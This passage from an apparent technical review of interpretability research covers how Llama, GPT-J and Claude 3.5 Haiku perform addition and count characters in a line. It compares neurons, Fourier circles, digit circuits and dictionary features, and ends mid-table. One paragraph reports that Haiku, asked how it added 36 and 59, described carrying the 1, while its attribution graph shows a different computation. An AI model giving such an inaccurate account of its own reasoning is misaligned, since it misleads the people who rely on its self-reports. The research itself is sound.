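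Information about the approximate size of the sum must therefore come from somewhere else. The researchers suspect that the threshold of 0.4 may have excluded some neurons with long periods, because when they kept only the 28, most of the errors on plain sums occurred where both numbers were large. Llama could also use the two inputs, which attention heads have already copied to the last token. A starting hour of about 18 and a small offset are enough to rule out 2 and 42. When the researchers set the rest of the layer's neurons to zero, Llama still answered 81% of the questions about hours correctly, so much of the information about size probably comes from outside this MLP block.

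Conversely, some of the circles in the table seem unnecessary, because the remainder for period 20 already determines the other three. Several of the researchers work at the interpretability company Goodfire, which published a summary of the study. The summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the reason for the small circles "something of an open question" and suggests that they add precision. On a circle of period 20, the numbers 21 and 22 are only 18° apart and easy to confuse, while on a circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides.

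An ablation of the two neurons with period 2 supports this explanation. Neuron 10297 fires when one of the numbers is even and the other odd, while neuron 1712 fires only when both are even. Their output vectors point in nearly the same direction within the answer subspace, but neuron 1712 always has a negative activation, so the two push the answer in opposite directions. When the researchers set both to zero on the questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring months whose numbers have the wrong parity, so Llama's predictions were still approximately right but less precise.

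Each of these two neurons follows a narrow rule about odd and even numbers. Removing them causes an error of one place, as the circles predict. A heuristic account could also fit this result, since losing a parity rule should cause parity errors. But the circles have the advantage of explaining why a model with a rule for last digits would need a separate rule for parity.

### A circle that the model does not add on

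Work before this study had given good reason to think that Llama adds months using a circular representation of them. In 2024, Engels and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama answered 143 of 144 correctly, and Mistral answered 125. In both models, the representations of the months formed a circle at the position of the month's token.

They tested whether the models use this circle by changing a month's position on it. They reduced the models' vectors to their five main directions of variation and fitted a circle within those directions. Then they moved a model's state to the point for a different month and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended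 mainly on the angle. They concluded that such circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

Feucht and colleagues found the same circle at the month's token in Llama-3.1-8B. But at the last token, where Llama does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Llama had already computed the sum in layer 18, using circles with periods suited to the decimal system.

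The two sets of results are compatible. Later layers get the month mentioned in the question from the circle of months, so moving a point on the circle from August to September changes the answer. The answer would change whether the model then rotated around the circle or converted September to 9. The intervention by Engels and colleagues shows that the model gets the month from the circle, but not what it does with the month afterwards.

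Their results for GPT-2 give another reason for caution. GPT-2 also arranges months and weekdays in circles, yet it correctly answered only 10 of the 144 questions about months and 8 of the 49 about weekdays, so a model can contain a circle without being able to do the calculation the circle seems designed for.

Positions between two points on a circle may also mean less than they appear to. Engels and colleagues found that the words "very early" move Mistral's representation of a weekday slightly towards the day before, as if the circle recorded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large. They then pushed the model's state up to halfway towards the next day and asked it for the time of a train. The predicted time moved by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the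 circle moved it by one to two hours.

The same caution applies to the decimal circles. The evidence here includes transfers between tasks and neurons that write to the circles. Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the answer by moving points on the circles directly. For "four months after March", whose sum is 7, they set every circle to the angle for 6, which should give June. On average this worked in all four tasks, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size. Results also varied between prompts, and the method mostly failed on "three months after January" but mostly worked on "seven months after January".

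Goodfire acknowledges that its account is "incomplete" because the changes had to be so large. Circles ten times too large lie outside the model's usual range. The experiment shows that later layers can read a sum from the circles, but in normal use they may also rely on other information. The evidence also comes from a single model, and all the questions involved addition. The researchers did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?", so it is unknown whether Llama uses the same neurons to count backwards.

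### Neurons grouped by digit

Heuristic neurons can also be grouped into a more orderly structure by digit position. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit of a number on a separate circle. Adding 5 to a digit on its circle often changed the model's number accordingly. Baeumel and colleagues asked whether models also calculate one digit at a time, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

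They used additions and subtractions of three-digit numbers with no carrying. To find the neurons for a digit position, they sorted 1,000 prompts for each operation into classes that share the same pair of digits there. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both have 7 and 1 in the units position. Each neuron then received a Fisher score, which compares how much its activation varies between classes with how much it varies within them:

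$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The researchers chose the thresholds that made their later interventions work best. For addition in Llama-3-8B these were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. A score of 0.5 means that the two tens digits account for only a third of the variation in a neuron's activation.

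With such thresholds, the circuits include on average 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer. Different circuits nevertheless overlap little, at least at higher thresholds.

To test the circuits, Baeumel and colleagues copied a circuit's activations from one sum into another. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 and 123 + 562 is 685, so copying the units circuit's activations from the second sum into the first should change 579 to 575. They did this for 200 pairs of prompts in layers 15 to 24 of Llama-3-8B. The model's answer changed to exactly the intended number in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 69% for hundreds. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 34%.

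The effects are specific to a digit, but they also raise the probability of unintended answers. When the researchers copied the units circuit in Llama-3-8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability, and the intended answer gained 31. Answers that combined the two results' digits in other ways gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to answers that no combination of those digits would produce.

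Carrying is also hard to explain with separate digit circuits. The researchers copied the units circuit from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12, into 347 + 231, whose answer is 578. Across 200 such tests, results like 572 gained much more probability than results like 582, which would include the carried 1. The units circuit therefore supplies the last digit but apparently not the carry, and the researchers suggest that a separate mechanism handles carrying.

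Baeumel and colleagues propose that heuristic neurons are fragments of these circuits. To check this, they plotted the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each circuit and layer, at most 600 neurons, and looked for familiar patterns. In the units circuit they found a neuron for even results and another for results ending in 6. In the hundreds circuit they found one for results from 900 to 999. They describe the check as small, qualitative and preliminary, and do not report how many neurons fit each pattern.

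The selection method also makes some of this agreement unavoidable. Whether a result is even depends only on its last digit, so a neuron that detects even results will score highly only for the units position. A stronger test would start with neurons that already have heuristic labels and check whether each belongs to one circuit. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 would be a hard case, because its rule depends on the hundreds and tens digits together.

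The digit-circuit and circle accounts match for the last digit, because remainders for periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on that digit. They differ for larger numbers. A neuron with period 20 responds to the last digit and to whether the tens digit is odd or even, so it would belong partly to two digit circuits. Adding angles on a circle of period 20 or 100 also needs no separate carry.

The two teams found very different numbers of neurons, 28 in one layer versus most of the neurons in ten layers, partly because they selected them differently. Selecting by Fisher score includes any neuron that responds to a digit, even if its output doesn't contribute to the answer, while Feucht and colleagues required a neuron to write strongly to the answer subspace. Neither team tested the other's grouping on its own neurons. Patching only the neurons with period 20 would help compare the groupings, because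 one digit should change if the neurons form digit circuits, whereas the units and tens can change together if they represent a circle.

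## Addition and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described with dictionary features

Researchers at Anthropic have described addition using dictionary features instead of neurons or circles. They studied the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and analysed two-digit sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then followed the same features into other kinds of text. Nikankin and colleagues did not study Haiku, so any comparison with their heuristic neurons is also a comparison between different models.

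### Building an attribution graph

The method replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one block. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k\le \ell} D^{(k\to \ell)}\,a^{(k)}$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and $D^{(k\to\ell)}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

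In a smaller test model, replacing every MLP block with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed amounts, and they freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the real run. On that prompt, the copy's output matches the model's exactly. Everything between two features is now linear, so the influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

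$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of the influences on it. An attribution graph maps these influences from the input tokens, through the features, to the possible answers. The full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps only the most influential nodes, typically about a tenth of them. This loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

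The graph doesn't show why a head attends to one token and not another, because the attention patterns are frozen. Its error terms are also unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition is one of the successes.

### Following 36 + 59 through the graph

Like Nikankin and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues plotted activations on a map with one operand on each axis. They did this for every feature active at the equals sign, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found three main kinds of feature. Operand features respond to one of the two numbers, lookup features to a combination of both, and sum features to the result. For "36+59=", these features form parallel paths, of which the two clearest are:

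| Kind of feature | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Operand | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| Lookup | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Sum | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together the two paths give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are 10 apart, so the rough path only has to be accurate to within 5. Here its estimate, 92, is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, the next closest candidate.

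This procedure has no carrying step. The last-digit path supplies the 5 of 15 and drops the 1, while the rough path gets the tens digit right because it uses the size of both full numbers. A similar path in Llama would explain why Baeumel and colleagues found no carry in its units circuit, though Llama may work differently. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same features as before, so Haiku's explanation does not describe how it computed the sum.

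The lookup features are partly a consequence of how transcoders work. At the equals sign, a feature's input is roughly one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, $f(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)$. It follows that

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate a transcoder feature, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must activate it too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Because of it, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from two separate numbers, and the transcoder needs an intermediate step.

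The same constraint applies to plain neurons, but a gated neuron can avoid it because it multiplies two readings. Suppose that for 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 the readings are 1, 1, 2 and 0 from the gate, and 1, 1, 0 and 2 from the other weights. Each set of readings satisfies the equation. With ReLU as the gate's nonlinearity, the products are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which don't satisfy it. A transcoder for a gated model such as Llama may therefore need lookup features for a computation that the model's own neurons do in one step.

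### Suppressing parts of the graph

The graph describes the corrected copy, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. This may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 produced 91, and adding 6 to 6 would have given an answer ending in 2. Suppressing the rough-size features for the two numbers weakened the rough path and left the last-digit path alone. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread Haiku's guesses over a range of about five numbers.

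These results are good evidence that Haiku handles the sum's rough size and last digit separately, but weaker evidence that it has a separate part for 6 + 9. This is because a lookup feature writes a direction into the residual stream, and reversing that direction could change the last digit whether Haiku stores a table of digit pairs or adds angles on a circle of period 10.

### One lookup feature in unrelated texts

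The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation begins at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is 45. It was also active in a table of costs that rise by about $9,000 per row, just before the model had to predict the $35,820 that follows $26,880. Another example was in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

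In the citation, the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the answer but a strong effect through the later sum features, as expected from the graph.

The output of a lookup feature can also serve as an intermediate result. Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9". Together with features for the type of expression, they also activate features that lead to 27.

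Llama also reuses neurons across symbols, word problems and code, but those prompts all ask for a calculation. In the citation, Haiku first has to detect that addition would help. The lookup feature is general across contexts, but it still covers just one entry in the addition table.

### From a bag of heuristics to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues think their results broadly confirm the heuristic account. Their operand and sum features correspond to heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. They describe the mechanism as several intermediate heuristics rather than "a coherent procedural program". The narrow rules therefore still appear when the unit of analysis is the dictionary feature instead of the neuron.

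Ameisen and colleagues showed how the rules depend on one another by comparing the directions that each feature writes with those that later features read. This gives connections that hold for every prompt. Most connections between the features active on sums made sense. For example, a feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics", in which simple rules feed into more precise ones. Such a graph would count as an algorithm under Mueller and colleagues' broad definition if it were complete.

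The change of unit may not fully explain the difference in results. Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules one at a time, while the Anthropic researchers traced connections between features. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same tracing method works with neurons, so neurons that look like a collection of separate heuristics might also turn out to form a connected graph.

The feature description is also long. There are 55 unordered pairs of digits, so a complete last-digit path needs 55 lookup rules, whereas a circle of period 10 replaces them with one rule. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses Haiku's lookup features as an example of how finely transcoders can divide a computation. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the most compact way to divide the computation. They regard the helix in GPT-J as a complementary description,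 but some of Haiku's important features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, can't be described simply in terms of waves.

A more serious possibility is that the transcoder follows rules that the model does not use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and preliminary note, gives a simple example. The original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

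$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on this model normally learns the same two parts for each number. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this input and writes out its answer, although the model processes the input like any other. Training favours the extra feature because it replaces three active features with one. The same pressure could favour a single feature for 6 + 9 over several that represent waves.

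A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained for single layers show a path through seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder merges them all into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides interactions between the Copenhagen features and later Denmark features. The number of steps in an attribution graph may therefore differ from the number in the model.

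### Counting characters in a line

Lines in documents such as old emails and court rulings often have a maximum width. To continue such a document, a model has to work out the maximum width, how many characters are already in the current line and whether the next word fits. The input doesn't include the length of each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku does this, using prose with line breaks inserted at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually put the breaks in the right places.

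One prompt has lines of at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, so 8 remain, and the text should continue with " aluminum.", which needs 10. Haiku correctly starts a new line. In the attribution graph, features for the current character count and for the line width activate features for the space remaining. These combine with features for the next word to predict the line break.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the current character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active. Each feature looks like a range heuristic, much like the Llama neuron for results between 150 and 180.

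The researchers then averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of their variation. When the researchers rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight bends near the direction of each feature. The ten features, which each respond to a range of counts, together give an approximate position on a single curve.

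The curve is a compromise between two simpler layouts. If the model placed 150 counts along a straight line and kept neighbours distinguishable, the vectors for high counts would be far longer than those for low ones. If it gave each count its own perpendicular direction, it would need 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and the neighbours distinct. For points on a closed ring, the best such compromise is made of Fourier waves. Haiku's counts do not form a ring, but the variation captured by Fourier waves still came within 10% of that captured by the best possible directions.

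To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main directions from one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. In the prompt about aluminium, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the one for another count. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The evidence from another model is weaker. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a helix for the character count had little effect at ordinary line widths and increased errors only on wider lines.

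### Comparing two curves by rotation

Haiku stores the line width on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Attention heads compare the two curves. A head computes how strongly to attend to an earlier token by transforming the vectors at both positions and taking their dot product. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width.

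The principle is easiest to see on a single circle. Place the count $i$ and the width $k$ at the angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$, and let the head rotate the count forward by $d$ places. The product is then

$$\cos\omega(i+d-k)$$

If the circle is large enough that the counts do not wrap around, this is greatest when $k-i=d$, meaning $d$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the count and the width lay on straight lines through the origin, their product would grow with both and would not peak near the end of a line. The formula closely resembles the Clock's logit, $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, but here, unlike in GPT-J, researchers found the rotation in the model's weights.

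One head's output can be much the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the distances near the end of a line. Late in the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. This boundary, fitted to average vectors, ranked a real line break above a real non-break 91% of the time.

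The researchers also used the mechanism to predict what would disrupt Haiku's line breaking. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in files that list changes to computer code they attend to "@@", which marks a new starting point. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it too, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive pairs were mainly code symbols, and they also tended to draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

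### Crude estimates that build the curve

The components that produce the curve follow crude rules. Five attention heads in the first layer produce most of it, and their combined output predicts the character count well ($R^2=0.93$). For the first $s$ tokens of a line, a head attends only to the previous line break. After that, it spreads its attention over up to $r$ tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so the head adds an estimate of about $4s$ characters while it attends to the line break, and about $4(s+r)$ once the line break is out of range. With made-up values of $s=5$ and $r=10$, the estimates are 20 and 60. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

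Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of several heads' outputs forms a curve. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and using eleven heads across both layers raises $R^2$ to 0.97.

These heads all follow the same rule with different values of $s$ and $r$, just as the neurons in the small modular addition networks follow one formula with different frequencies and phases. When examined one at a time, the heads look like a bag of heuristics. A collection of rough estimates and a single orderly count can therefore describe the same computation at different levels.

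### The cost of many features for one curve

Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A point on the curve determines which features are active and how strongly, and the active features locate the point. The description in features is longer. If ten features represented the count and ten the width, it would list up to 100 connections for each head that compares the two, while the description in curves would contain one rotation. The researchers call this extra length a "complexity tax". Olah likewise counts the use of many features for one curve as a failure of simplicity, which makes a model harder to understand. He distinguishes it from the failure in his toy example, where the description is false.

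The features were still essential for finding the curves. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress. They did not know that Haiku represents the count and the width separately, or that it keeps the width only at line breaks. From the features, they learned which quantities to look for and where. The curve is also easy to plot only because researchers can compute the true count for every token, and few concepts have such an obvious scale.

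Single features can also be misread. Before plotting their maps, Ameisen and colleagues thought the lookup feature for 6 + 9 detected sums ending in 5. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports features that are most active at particular positions in a line, and finds that automatically generated labels often miss these features' role in counting.

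A larger dictionary might divide a curve ever more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle and found that dozens of features could each take a small arc before the benefit levelled off. They also modelled how a dictionary of $N$ features would divide its capacity. Suppose that the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that spending $n$ features on a concept leaves an error proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta<\alpha$, the number of concepts that the dictionary represents at all grows only as

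$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

so the share of the dictionary that goes to new concepts shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, a single common curve took up so much of a dictionary of 100 million features that it found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues left open whether this splitting happens in real models. In their toy data, it stopped early when points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. Gurnee and colleagues found no runaway splitting for character counts, since features from dictionaries of different sizes covered the curve with very similar ranges. Some features did split by line width, though. Three of them covered counts from about 20 to 45: one responded on all lines, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

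Dictionary features describe other curves less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined how they represent years, colours, temperatures and other continuous concepts. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the space that contains the curve. At the other extreme, each feature would cover its own stretch of the curve. The autoencoders fell between the two, which the researchers call dilution. Many features overlapped and were partly redundant, and a good reconstruction needed far more of them than the space has dimensions. For years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit and others for the decade. This resembles the split between last digit and rough size in addition, although the model isn't adding anything here.

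Narrow dictionary features are therefore poor evidence that a model represents a quantity in separate pieces, because the training method favours such pieces. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes the same argument about hierarchies, showing that dictionary learning will split a broad concept into narrower ones even if the model represents the hierarchy. The argument doesn't carry over directly to neurons, because no one trains a language model's neurons to be sparse in this way. The narrow rules in Llama need another explanation, such as thresholds applied to waves.

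Bhalla and colleagues also tried to put the pieces back together without knowing the concept in advance. Features that belong to one curve need not point in similar directions, and grouping them by direction failed. Instead, the researchers recorded whether each feature was active ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=-1$) and fitted the model

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active. A strongly positive $J_{ij}$ means that two features tend to be active together, and a strongly negative one means that they tend not to be. Negative values count as links as well as positive ones, because features for different stretches of one curve are rarely active at the same time. By the same reasoning, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 and one for results between 400 and 430 could be parts of one structure even if they never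 fire together.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

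## Dictionary features compared with neurons across models

Llama's neurons and Haiku's dictionary features differ in both model and unit. Two studies from 2026 compare neurons with dictionary features within the same model. Arora and colleagues tested whether a circuit needs more neurons than dictionary features. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many dictionary features are close copies of neurons.

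### Why earlier comparisons disfavoured neurons

In earlier benchmarks, circuits built from single coordinates of the model were much larger than circuits built from dictionary features. Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to two choices in those benchmarks.

The first was where to measure. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, whereas "neurons" here means the units of its hidden layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, and each neuron usually contributes to nearly all of those coordinates. A circuit therefore preserves a neuron's whole effect if it keeps the neuron, but only part of that effect if it keeps a few output coordinates. The output coordinates are also not a privileged basis.

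The second choice was how to find the parts that matter. Llama, like GPT-J, has too many neurons to patch one by one, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients. Earlier work mostly used Integrated Gradients. If $h$ is a neuron's activation on one prompt, $h'$ its activation on a contrasting prompt and $m$ the measure of performance, the estimate is

$$(h-h')\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\ \text{ at }\ h'+\tfrac{i}{k}(h-h')$$

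This averages the gradient over $k$ steps between the two activations. Each step needs a separate backward pass, and the estimates are noisy in deep networks.

Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass. RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers, set to the values they have on the given prompt. It then multiplies $h-h'$ by the gradient in this simplified model. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns in the same way.

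Gated neurons need a correction. With its nonlinearity frozen at a factor $s$, a gated neuron computes $h=s\,(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$. Because $x$ appears twice, multiplying the input by the gradient gives

$$x\cdot\nabla h = 2h$$

The method would therefore credit the neuron's inputs with twice its activation, and the credit would double again at every gated block on the path. RelP halves the gradient there. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested their circuits on the real model.

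### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Harder sentences put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and tested it on 40 others. They measured how far the logit of the right verb form exceeded that of the wrong one. They varied a circuit's size by changing how many of the highest-scoring parts they kept, and set the other parts to their average values.

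With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The dictionary circuits also had an advantage because they could include the autoencoder's error term, which nobody can interpret.

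Arora and colleagues also found neurons competitive with dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, a dictionary four times as wide did not make the circuits much smaller. In Llama, neurons kept their advantage over output coordinates when the circuit was chosen from single sentences instead of contrasting pairs. This matters because ordinary text rarely comes in such pairs.

The researchers also inspected a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons are mostly in middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. At the last word before the verb, they are in late layers and track the form of the verb. One neuron fires on plural nouns in several languages, another before forms of "be", and a third at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino". These neurons respond to partial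 cues to number, much as Llama's arithmetic neurons respond to partial cues to a sum, so narrow rules are not limited to arithmetic. But the researchers inferred the rules from example texts and did not test them by replacing the neurons' activations with the values the rules predict.

A small circuit can still be a poor explanation. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, about models trained to have few non-zero weights, warns that researchers who aim only for small circuits with good task performance may get misleading explanations. Arora and colleagues partly guarded against this by ablating the circuit itself. Their circuit is also less compact once it includes connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

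The comparison used sparse autoencoders, which are not the strongest alternative to neurons. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features are significantly easier to interpret than autoencoder features trained on the same model and data. Equal circuit size also doesn't establish whether 200 neurons are as easy to understand as 200 features.

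### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used dictionary features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found one group of features for Texas and another that promotes "Austin", which suggests that Haiku works out the state as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this form.

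For the question about Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons, leaving out 12 that had turned up in every dataset and at many token positions. The researchers then picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A language model had written the descriptions, and an automatic test had selected the ones that best predicted each neuron's activations.

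To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed Llama's most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's label for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the answer from the capital to the state.

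These tests are good evidence that Llama identifies the state before the capital and that researchers can find this step without training a dictionary. However, the clarity of the result depends heavily on how the neurons are grouped. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the label "Dallas" fits the group better than it fits either neuron. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". The six groups also match categories the researchers already knew from Haiku. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them.

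The same method gave a clearer result for addition. The researchers traced 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and scored each neuron by how well its contribution to the answer separated sums with a given last digit from all others. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For every last digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9. The researchers also tested for remainders after division by other numbers from 2 to 9 and found strong neurons only for 2 and 5, the divisors of 10. The circles in GPT-J and Llama also have short periods of 2 and 5. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may reflect a rough estimate of the sum.

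The automatic descriptions of these neurons rarely mention arithmetic. One neuron contributes when a sum ends in 7, but its description concerns years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents or history. Another contributes when the tens digit is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, president in the 1960s. Labels based only on ordinary text would therefore miss these neurons' role in sums.

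### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from neurons and from transcoder features for the same prompts, and noticed that the two kinds of graph overlapped. Many features had a matching neuron that responded to similar texts, promoted similar tokens and had similar connections.

To compare the two units precisely, they needed a single input direction for each neuron, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights. When it is strongly active, its activation is roughly $(g_n\cdot x)(u_n\cdot x)$, and the gradient is

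$$\nabla h_n \approx (u_n\cdot x)\,g_n + (g_n\cdot x)\,u_n$$

If $g_n\cdot x$ and $u_n\cdot x$ are both positive and similar in size, the neuron is most sensitive to the direction $u_n+g_n$. If $u_n\cdot x$ is negative instead, the direction is $u_n-g_n$. Each neuron therefore gives two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with one input direction and one output direction.

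A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose input and output directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the corresponding direction of the same neuron. The researchers used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, whereas two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0. In most of the transcoders, the matching features formed a separate cluster, so the threshold does not divide a continuous range of similarities.

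The study covered 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives six of them, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Neuron features in the dictionary, second half of layers | Share of active features, first half | Share of active features, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 22% | 53% |
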